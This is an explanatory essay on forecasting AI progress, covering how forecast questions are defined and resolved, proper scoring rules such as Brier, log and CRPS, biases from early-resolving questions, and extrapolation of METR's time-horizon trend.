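AI Digest's survey for 2025 gave people outdated starting figures for SWE-bench Verified and for revenue. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the starting figure for time horizons was correct when the survey opened, but METR published a much higher one before it closed. Organisers can date every starting figure and every answer so that readers don't assume someone forecasting in April had the same information as someone forecasting in May.

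Forecasters who skim a question can miss even a clear definition. AI Digest asked for annualised revenue, which can be much higher than full-year revenue when a company is growing fast. Of the 33 explanations forecasters gave, Epoch AI found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two to full-year revenue, and 22 to neither. Reported results can also change after publication, as when Epoch corrected its best OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%. A question should therefore specify whose figure counts and on what date.

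Sometimes a forecast can't be scored because the measure it depends on is dropped. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' ability to persuade people from medium to high, and the median forecast was a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, so the question could not be resolved. The organisers were right not to count this as "no", since a company can drop a category for reasons unrelated to what its models can do. The other risk questions also depended on OpenAI's decisions and could have become unanswerable too.

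LiveCodeBench Pro, by contrast, stayed in use, but its problems changed. The Forecasting Research Institute explained that GPT-5.2's 33% on one set would be the minimum answer to its forecasting question, even if models did worse on later sets. Counting the best score on any set rewards luck. Suppose a model has a one-in-three chance of solving each problem and never improves. On one set of 15 problems, it will solve five on average. If it tries four such sets, its best result will average about seven, or 46%. Some of the apparent progress would then come from having several attempts. The organisers could avoid this by using one fixed set or averaging the scores across all sets.

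Some questions have no outside measure, so a panel settles them. The same institute's panel considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The organisers asked what share of the panel's members would say in December 2030 that each scenario was closest to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but expects a quarter of the panel to disagree, should answer 25%. In November 2025 the institute reworded the result to say that the average expert expected 23% of members to choose the rapid scenario.

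The new wording is accurate, but the answer still depends on what people in 2030 consider rapid. If they are used to capable AI by then, they may use "moderate" for a pace they would have called "rapid" in 2025, which would make the question a poor measure of progress.

### Two wordings, 56 years apart

The most striking apparent effect of wording is the 56-year gap between AI researchers' 2024 dates for automating all tasks (2042) and all occupations (2098). Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large, but think differences in the definitions and in how they asked the questions may contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the 2023 gap at more than 69 years.

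According to Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the first milestone is reached when unaided machines can do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is reached when, "for any occupation", people could build machines to carry it out better and more cheaply. If machines can do every task, they can do every task in every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first.

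The form of the answer matters too. In the 2023 survey, the median answers from people asked for a number of years and from people asked for a probability were:

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20 | 30% |
| All occupations | 70 | 2% |

The two answers for "all tasks" are 20 percentage points apart, but they should match, since even odds in 20 years means a 50% chance within 20 years. A forecaster can check for the same inconsistency by answering the coding question both ways. After filling in the dates, they should cover them up and write down the chance of a pass by the end of 2027, 2029 and 2031. If the two sets of answers disagree, they should reconsider them before recording either.

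Adamczewski also found that people report the "all tasks" date far more often than the other, much later date, so readers may not know that the same researchers gave both.

### The Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the coding at a company trying to build AGI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as an AI that, with 5% of the company's computing power and no human coders, would do the work as fast as human coders would without AI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the same milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

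This is closer to what people want to know than any benchmark score, but nobody will observe it. A reader objected that no company faces this choice, and that either option would seriously damage a company near the threshold. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the milestone had arrived and have no way to settle it. A member of the AI Futures Project acknowledged these weaknesses but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. Another reader suggested using the point when spending on AI reaches a certain fraction of payroll. You could check that in a company's accounts, but the result would also depend on the price of AI.

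The forecasters disagree about how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo's median estimate is an 80% time horizon of one year, and Lifland's is 125 years. Kokotajlo's version of their model gave a date of June 2028. Using Lifland's slightly slower growth rate for time horizons moved the date to October 2028, and using Lifland's 125 years as well moved it to December 2029. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it isn't clear whether any finite time horizon would be enough. They now give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, and Kokotajlo estimates that a 20-fold speed-up would correspond to an Automated Coder.

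The AI Futures Project also found that it hadn't settled whether its forecasts accounted for governments slowing AI down. Some of its members had assumed one thing while the project's documents implied another. Since August 2026 the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible. If a government had ordered a pause before then and AI had advanced more slowly than forecast, nobody could have said whether the forecasts were wrong.

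Benchmark questions are much easier to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute only has to read METR's results to learn when a model can do eight-hour tasks with 80% success. But METR's tasks are tidier than a company's, so a "yes" wouldn't show whether a company could do without its engineers. The measurements may also stop. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up on time horizons by 2027, because building longer tasks and timing people on them costs so much more. METR has since introduced longer tasks, but a question written for the old tasks needs a rule about whether the new results count.

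Confusing milestones can also make forecasts seem to change more or less than they have. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is about almost complete automation of AI research, which includes much more than coding. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's headline forecast was for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which all its forecasters expected in 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Quickly, There's No Time*. In spring, Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected an Automated Coder in mid-2028 and mid-2030 respectively. By the project's definition, a Superhuman AI Researcher must also be an Automated Coder, so Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved by more than the dates alone suggest.

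### Platforms, markets and bets

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, people give probabilities and the site combines them. In a prediction market, they buy shares that pay out if something happens, so the price works as a probability. Both keep dated records that forecasters can't quietly rewrite, but the question still has to be precise. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predictions* is a market about Marcus's list of things AI wouldn't be able to do. Its creator planned to settle it by "general consensus", conceded that this wasn't well defined, and promised not to bet. That promise was fair to the traders, but they were still partly forecasting the creator's opinion, much as the panel's experts were forecasting one another's votes.

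A bet makes both sides agree on terms. Marcus and Brundage signed theirs on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. These stakes make sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

Marcus needs only about a 9% chance of winning to break even, so we can infer much more about Brundage's confidence than Marcus's from the odds. In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page showed a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. The tasks overlap, so most of the difference between the forecasts probably comes from the number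 of tasks required and the extra time.

The terms are good because they set a deadline, rule out using ten separate systems, and count a task if AI could do it at reasonable cost, even if no company has tried. The two men also clarified the rules in public. After a mathematician raised concerns about the task of translating proofs into a form computers can check, they limited it to proofs that rely on existing libraries of formal mathematics and set the pass mark at 20 out of 20.

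The coding task is less exact. Like the one on Marcus's 2022 list, it requires more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, but the terms don't specify how many programs AI must write, how long anyone should search for bugs, or whether a harmless bug counts. Few human programmers would pass under a strict reading. Other tasks require books of Pulitzer quality and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, which are partly matters of taste. Marcus and Brundage leave these questions to a panel of judges with broad discretion. The judges may reach a sensible verdict, but forecasters have to predict how they will rule as well as what AI will be able to do.

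Bets settled by published numbers avoid this problem, but the numbers may not capture the event being forecast. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) bet $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of about 17%. They defined a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's annual revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion. Anyone can check these figures, and both AI companies have stayed far above their thresholds. But share prices could have halved without meeting the bet's definition of a crash, and both men admitted that good criteria were hard to find.

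Marcus has also publicly offered bets to Elon Musk. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk's optimism about AGI. When Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, Marcus offered another bet, and an investor raised the stake to $10 million, as Marcus describes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Such an offer commits only the person who makes it. Until someone accepts, the two sides don't have to agree on what "smarter than any one human" means, which is the hardest part of writing the question.

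## How are such forecasts scored?

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% probability to AI achieving a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI did achieve it, so the specialists' forecast was better, but how much better depends on the scoring rule.

### Yes-or-no forecasts

For a single forecast, the Brier score (lower is better) is

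(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 and the specialists 0.835.

As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier proposed this rule in 1950 because he wanted one that dishonest forecasters couldn't exploit. The proof that it works is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The score they should expect is

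*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. An honest forecast therefore has a better expected score than any other. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper.

Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If we drop the square and score the plain distance between *p* and *y*, someone who believes 40% expects a score of 0.48 for saying 40% and 0.40 for saying 0%. Another rule counts only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that this rule is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives all forecasts on the same side the same score. The superforecasters and specialists would have tied on the Olympiad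 question under this rule.

The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and all other scores are negative. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored ln 0.023 = −3.77 and the specialists scored −2.45. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

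The two rules differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. The table shows how many events a forecaster would have to predict at 90%, and see happen, to offset one bad miss and return to the average score of someone who always says 50%.

| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Log score | Successes needed (Brier) | Successes needed (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | 0.835 | −2.45 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
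| 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.77 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 | 3.1 | 10.6 |

The Brier score can't exceed 1, so a forecaster who gives 0.1% to an event that happens scores only slightly worse than one who gives 2.3%. The log score depends on ratios and has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens scores minus infinity. Adamczewski found that this difference matters when AI Impacts fits curves to researchers' answers. One researcher had given a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The squared error is only about 0.01, although the odds are several hundred times too high. He therefore recommends a logarithmic measure.

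The log score can be inconveniently severe. Organisers of an American influenza forecasting contest replaced any score below −10 with −10, but Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that this makes the rule improper. They suggest using the log score where a single misguided forecast would have very serious consequences. It seems the better choice for a company deciding whether to prepare for AI that can do most of its programming, because forecasts of 2% and 0.1% might lead to quite different plans.

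One question is not enough to show which group forecasts better under either rule. If the true chance of AI succeeding was 3%, the superforecasters made the better forecast and were unlucky. Had AI failed at the Olympiad, they would have scored better by only 0.007 on the Brier scale. To make up for what they lost on this question, they would need AI to fail on about 17 similar questions by the Brier score, or about 20 by the log score.

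Scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable either. Because of the term *q*(1 − *q*), even a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities will average 0.25 on coin tosses and 0.09 on events with a 10% chance. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds compared AI models with superforecasters who had answered entirely different questions, so they adjusted the Brier scores for difficulty. The best AI systems scored 0.102 and trailed the superforecasters by 0.017, a gap the researchers considered equal to about a year of AI progress. Average scores can therefore be close even when forecasters differ noticeably in skill.

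### Forecasts of a number

Ajeya Cotra's January forecast for the best time horizon of 2026 consists of three percentiles. To score a forecast like this, we can use quantile loss, also called pinball loss. If *τ* is the percentile written as a fraction, *x* is the forecast for it and *y* is the outcome, the loss is

*τ*(*y* − *x*) if the outcome is higher than *x*

(1 − *τ*)(*x* − *y*) if it is lower

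For the 80th percentile, the penalty is 0.8 for each hour the forecast is too low and 0.2 for each hour it is too high. Raising the forecast by an hour therefore reduces the penalty by 0.8 if the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.2 if the outcome is lower. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 20% chance of being higher, which is what an 80th percentile means, so the rule is proper.

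METR's old tasks couldn't settle this forecast, so the outcomes below are hypothetical. The last two columns use a logarithmic scale, where each unit is a doubling instead of an hour.

| Percentile | Forecast | Loss if outcome is 30 hours | Loss if outcome is 100 hours | 30 hours, in doublings | 100 hours, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 15 hours | 3.0 | 17.0 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 50th | 24 hours | 3.0 | 38.0 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
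| 80th | 40 hours | 2.0 | 48.0 | 0.08 | 1.06 |
| Average | | 2.7 | 34.3 | 0.15 | 0.88 |

An outcome of 100 hours is about 13 times as bad for the forecaster as an outcome of 30 when scored in hours, and about six times as bad when scored in doublings. If the horizon is 100 hours one year and 1,000 the next, an average in hours will depend almost entirely on the second year.

The scale also affects whether bold or cautious forecasters seem more accurate. Suppose one person forecasts a horizon of 10 hours, another forecasts 160, and it turns out to be 40. The first was off by 30 hours and the second by 120, but both were off by two doublings. Scoring in hours therefore penalises people less for expecting too little growth than for expecting too much. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) make this argument about epidemics in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, and show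 that the error on a logarithmic scale measures how far a forecaster misjudged the growth rate. The best time horizon was about five hours when Cotra made her forecast, so her median implied 2.3 doublings in a year, whereas reaching 100 hours would have taken 4.3.

When Bosse and colleagues rescored European forecasts of COVID-19 on a logarithmic scale, the ranking of the models changed. Models that had missed the start of a rise scored worse than before, and models that had missed a fall after a peak scored better. Time horizons also grow by multiplication, so a logarithmic scale is the natural choice for them. Errors in hours could still matter more to someone who wants to know how much work an agent can take over.

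Three percentiles leave out most of what a forecaster believes. If we have the whole distribution, we can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome of *x* or less. For every possible threshold *x*, we ask whether the outcome was at or below it, calculate the Brier score for *F*(*x*), and add up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*y* ≤ *x*])² d*x*

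The term in square brackets is 1 if the outcome is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. For a forecaster who names a single number with complete certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome. The CRPS also equals twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles, so doubling the averages in the table gives a rough estimate of Cotra's CRPS, about 5 hours for an outcome of 30 hours and 69 hours for an outcome of 100 hours.

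Unlike the log score, the CRPS rewards forecasts for being close to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a daily count, one centred on 60 with a wide spread and one centred on 80 with a narrower spread. The actual count is 190. The log score slightly favours the first forecast, because its wider spread gave 190 a little more probability. An approximation to the CRPS favours the second, because most of its percentiles were nearer to 190. Bracher and colleagues think the second forecast would have been more useful to a hospital ordering beds, although neither would have led it to order nearly enough.

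### Milestones that haven't arrived

We can't calculate the error in a forecast date until the milestone arrives, but we can learn something about it before then. If no AI system has passed the coding test by January 2028, a forecaster who was nearly sure that one would have by then has done badly. Statisticians call the milestone's date censored when they know only that it is later than the day they last checked.

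Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Their solution also works for AI forecasts. Let *f*(*t*) be the forecaster's probability density at date *t*, meaning the probability per month or year around that date, and let *F*(*c*) be their probability that the milestone arrives by the review date *c*. The score is

ln *f*(*t*) if the milestone arrived at *t*

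ln(1 − *F*(*c*)) if it hasn't arrived by *c*

The second line is the log of the probability that the forecaster gave to "not yet". *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that this rule is proper. All forecasters must use the same unit of time, because a density per year is twelve times the same density per month.

The coding test takes place only twice a year, so we can replace the density with the probability of a first pass in a particular draw. The example forecaster from the previous section gave a 10% chance of a pass by December 2027 and 25% by June 2028, which leaves 15% for the June draw itself. Compare them with someone bolder:

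| | Example forecaster | Bolder forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass by December 2027 | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of a first pass in June 2028 | 15% | 20% |
| Score in January 2028 if no system has passed | ln 0.90 = −0.11 | ln 0.40 = −0.92 |
| Final score if a system first passes in June 2028 | ln 0.15 = −1.90 | ln 0.20 = −1.61 |

In January 2028 the bolder forecaster is well behind, but by the summer they are ahead. Both scores are fair at the time. The bolder forecaster gave an even chance of a system passing in June if none had passed by December, while the example forecaster's figures imply a chance of only one in six. If no system passes by the final deadline in 2032, each forecaster's score is the log of the probability they gave to that outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a similar rule for answers outside a question's range.

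One published adaptation of the CRPS to unfinished questions counts errors beyond the review date if the event has happened, but ignores those dates if it hasn't. Rindt and colleagues show that, with a fixed review date, forecasters would then score best by claiming that the event was certain to happen by that date, whatever they believed. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for a fixed review date by ignoring everything after it in both cases.

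All these methods assume that the review date doesn't depend on when the milestone arrives. That is true of a review scheduled every December, but not of an article somebody writes because AI has just done something astonishing.

### Early arrivals and early failures

Suppose that at the end of 2021 a perfectly calibrated group of forecasters considers 100 unrelated milestones. They give each milestone a 5% chance of arriving in each year from 2022 to 2041, so their median arrival date for each is the end of 2031.

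By the end of 2026, about 25 milestones will have arrived, as many as the forecasters expected. But a reviewer who looks only at these 25 will think the forecasters were far too pessimistic, because all 25 came before the median date, by seven and a half years on average. About ten had arrived by the end of 2023, and the forecasters had given each milestone only a 10% chance of arriving by then. The other 75 milestones will bring the average error back to zero, but the reviewer would have to wait until 2041 to see that.

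Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew their exact probabilities. The forecaster's probabilities looked too low at every review until the last deadline had passed. The effect also appears in real data. Only 35 of the 2,018 Metaculus questions resolved by August 2024 had later deadlines, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

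Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if we already know the answer, but this can mean waiting a long time. If forecasters give a full probability distribution over dates, we can instead compare how many events have happened so far with how many they expected.

Dillon's early review, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found that the two approaches could give opposite impressions. Seven of Metaculus's 41 questions about when AI milestones would arrive had answers, and six of those seven milestones had come earlier than forecast. Across all 41 questions, forecasters had given 11 milestones at least a 25% chance of arriving by the time of the review. Even at the lowest probabilities Dillon's groupings allow, almost six of those 11 would be expected to arrive, but four did. If anything, the forecasters had expected too much progress.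 The sample is small, though, and Dillon thought that one of the unanswered questions perhaps should have counted as an arrival.

The Olympiad result may have a similar problem. A chart in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows forecasts of the year in which AI would win gold. If the question asked for a year, it could be scored by 2025 only if AI had already won. A low probability for an early win would then count only if that win happened, making the forecast look bad. The 2.3% forecast would still be a poor one, but the question would be weaker evidence of a general bias than one with a fixed date.

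Selection can also make people look too optimistic. Suppose 100 people each predict when the same milestone will arrive, with five choosing the end of each year from 2024 to 2043, and it arrives in January 2034. Half the dates are too early and half are too late. But a reviewer who collects failed predictions at the start of 2027 will find only the 15 for 2024, 2025 and 2026, all of which were too early, because nobody can yet show that any of the others are wrong.

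A chief executive's claim about the next six months is likely to be listed as a failure long before a sceptic's claim about 2050, because its deadline comes sooner. Two reviewers can study the same unbiased group of forecasters in the same month and reach opposite conclusions if one collects milestones that have been reached and the other collects forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

Early answers can also distort the forecasts themselves. Metaculus awards points as soon as a question has an answer. If the question is whether something will happen before 2030, a high forecast can earn points next month, while the penalty for being wrong comes only in 2030. Suppose someone believes there is a 30% chance that the event happens, that it can only happen early, and that points now are worth 1.5 times as much to them as points at the deadline. The formula in *Time preference effects in forecasting*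 (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) implies that this person does best under the Brier score by forecasting 39%.

Hoga and Lehmann found this pattern among 202 active Metaculus forecasters. When the forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time if it had a fixed date, such as an election result, but 17.1% of the time if it could happen at any time before a deadline. The difference remained after Hoga and Lehmann adjusted for subject and compared each forecaster with themselves. The distortion reversed on a limited set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, which fits the explanation about points better than the idea that people are too ready to expect sudden events. Only about 3% of the forecasts concerned AI, and most looked less than a year ahead.

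*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a worse case, on platforms that weight a Brier score by the share of the question's lifetime in which the forecaster took part. If a 100-day question ends after ten days, anyone who forecast throughout those ten days gets full weight. In one example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 1% does best by entering 100%. To fix this, Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask about a fixed date and award no points until then, which also prevents results that arrive early from misleading reviewers.

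### Testing for bias

A group can score well and still be biased. On 41 yes-or-no questions about AI progress, Dillon found that Metaculus forecasters had a Brier score of 0.2027, almost exactly what they should have expected from their own probabilities. But those probabilities implied that about 17 of the answers would be yes, and only 11 were.

The simplest test of direction is to count how many outcomes exceeded the median forecast. With 20 independent questions and sound medians, 15 or more outcomes will exceed their medians only about 2% of the time. The questions must come from a list fixed in advance, and all of them must have answers.

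Counting how often progress was faster or slower than forecast can miss overconfidence. On 16 numerical questions about AI, Dillon found that progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight, which shows no sign of bias in either direction. But only two outcomes fell between the forecasters' 25th and 75th percentiles, where about eight should have been, so the forecasters were overconfident. Anyone who looked only at the questions where progress was faster would have concluded that they underestimated AI.

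A calibration plot helps to separate underestimation from overconfidence. It groups forecasts by probability and shows how often the events in each group happened. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the points lie near the diagonal. For questions about whether AI will do something by a certain date, underestimating progress puts the points above the diagonal throughout. Overconfidence puts them above it at low probabilities and below it at high ones. Each group needs many questions, so the four AI results from the 2022 tournament are far too few.

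Forecasters can also be well calibrated while knowing little. Suppose 30% of milestones arrive on time. Someone who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who can tell which two-thirds of the milestones have a 10% chance and which third has a 70% chance is equally well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.13. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that judging forecasters by calibration can even penalise useful forecasting.

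Another test is to shift all of a group's forecasts earlier or later and score them again. When Levermore did this with the 2016 survey, shifting in either direction made the score worse, which is evidence against a large general bias. If shifting every date earlier had clearly improved the score, that would have been evidence that the group had underestimated AI progress, and the shift with the best score would have given an estimate of how much.

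We can tell whether a large error reflects poor forecasting or a hard question by comparing the forecast with a baseline. If Cotra had predicted no change, giving five hours for all three percentiles, her average loss would have been 12.5 for an outcome of 30 hours and 47.5 for an outcome of 100. The loss from her actual forecast would have been 79% lower in the first case and 28% lower in the second. Even a forecast that missed by a lot could therefore have been clearly better than assuming no change, though a trend line is a harder baseline to beat.

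Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament beat neither the no-change rule nor the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute reports weak evidence that the medians of their forecasts beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that the medians beat the trend. These comparisons cover all the subjects in the tournament, so they don't measure how the forecasters would have done against a trend line for AI alone.

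### Twenty questions and one breakthrough

The 2% chance of seeing 15 high outcomes out of 20 assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance of a breakthrough in training that helps with everything. If it happens, each outcome has a 90% chance of exceeding its median forecast, and if it doesn't, each has a 40% chance. Overall, each outcome has a 50% chance, since

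0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

The medians are therefore exactly right. But the chance that 15 or more outcomes exceed them is now about 20%, because this happens almost every time there is a breakthrough. Someone who treats the questions as independent will think the result is ten times less likely than it is, and will wrongly conclude that the group underestimated AI.

The same problem affects the three benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If the three results were independent, the chance of getting all of them was about 1 in 740. If a single advance in language models would produce all three together, the chance could have been as high as 7.2%, or about 1 in 14. The results count against the superforecasters either way, but a 1 in 14 chance coming up is ordinary bad luck. The true chance is probably somewhere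 in between, since the same language models improved on all three tests.

No statistical correction fully solves this problem. Bracher and colleagues note that the usual test for comparing two forecasters has no widely accepted extension to forecasts that depend on one another across several series. Dillon's calculation of a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer developments has the same problem, so Dillon called it weak evidence.

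It helps to count rounds of forecasting instead of questions. If a group makes 20 forecasts a year for six years, a reviewer can score each year once, by whether most outcomes were above or below the medians. If the medians are sound and the years are independent, the chance that all six years come out above is 1 in 64. That is weaker evidence of underestimation than a calculation based on 120 questions would give, and it may still be too strong, because one breakthrough can produce surprises for several years. Adding more coding benchmarks to each round would hardly help. Forecasts made after the breakthrough, by people who know about it, are a better test of whether they still expect too little.

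## Do trend lines predict AI coding better than people do?

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple trend line. Extending a trend doesn't require an opinion about which tasks will be hard for AI, but it does require measurements on a consistent scale and a reason for choosing which past years to base the trend on. For AI coding, most people extend the trend in METR's time horizon.

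### How METR measures a time horizon

Drew Nguyen and Fithian describe the method METR used until its November 2026 update. METR wrote 228 software tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, each with a program that scores the result. Software engineers typically made about four attempts at each task. METR took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow engineer less influence than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

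METR then ran each AI model several times on each task and recorded only whether it succeeded. Let *p* be the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes. METR fits this curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* measures how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success, the left side of the equation is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. At 80%, the left side is ln 4, so the horizon is 2^((*α* − ln 4)/*β*) minutes.

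Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and its odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length:

| Length of task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 16 hours | even | 50% |
| 32 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The 80% horizon, the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time, is two doublings behind the 50% horizon. The two had grown at almost the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) concludes that, if horizons double every seven months, what AI can do half the time today it will do 80% of the time in 14 months. Claude Mythos Preview roughly fits this pattern.

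At its 50% horizon, a model can do some tasks reliably and others hardly at all, rather than having an even chance at each, so trying again often won't help. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model tried the same task repeatedly, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

They also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When they plotted each model's estimated ability, *α*, instead of its time horizon, the chart looked almost identical to METR's. The steady trend may describe growth in ability better than growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

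### Eighteen hours or forty-eight?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found in 2025 that the length of tasks AI could complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. If the seven-month doubling continued and applied to real work, AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month within five years.

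To extend such a trend, take the current horizon *H*₀ and the doubling time *d*. After *m* months the horizon will be

*H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*)

At the end of November 2025 the best model was Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Starting from five hours, the thirteen months to the end of 2026 give about 18 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 48 if it doubles every four. The gap between the two forecasts itself doubles about every nine months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends fitted trends to a working week, month and year of human labour. The same milestones are useful for comparing the two doubling times:

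| 50% horizon | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | August 2027 | November 2026 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | November 2028 | August 2027 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | December 2030 | October 2028 |

The choice of trend moves the last of these dates by more than two years, while a 20% error in the starting figure would move any of them by only a month or two.

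The faster trend line, which doubles every four months, has done better so far. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If a week is their 50% horizon, the faster line predicted it almost to the month, while the slower line predicted 16 hours by then. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year fell between the two lines and was also too low, although METR's latest figures come from a different set of tasks.

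One of the two trend lines predicted this well, but in January nobody knew which one to extend. To show that trend lines predict better than people, someone would have to state in advance a rule for choosing the line, then follow it for several years.

Other forecasters assume that each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the line curves upwards even on a logarithmic chart. Forecasts made this way can go wrong quickly. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that such a curve on *AI 2027*'s graph put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel the following spring, the best figure was still 1.5 hours. The graph contained an error, so the miss was not entirely due to the method.

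### Combining many benchmarks

Most benchmarks saturate within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one scale. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if other models have taken both tests. For model *m* and benchmark *b*, the predicted score is

*σ*(*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores by 179 models.

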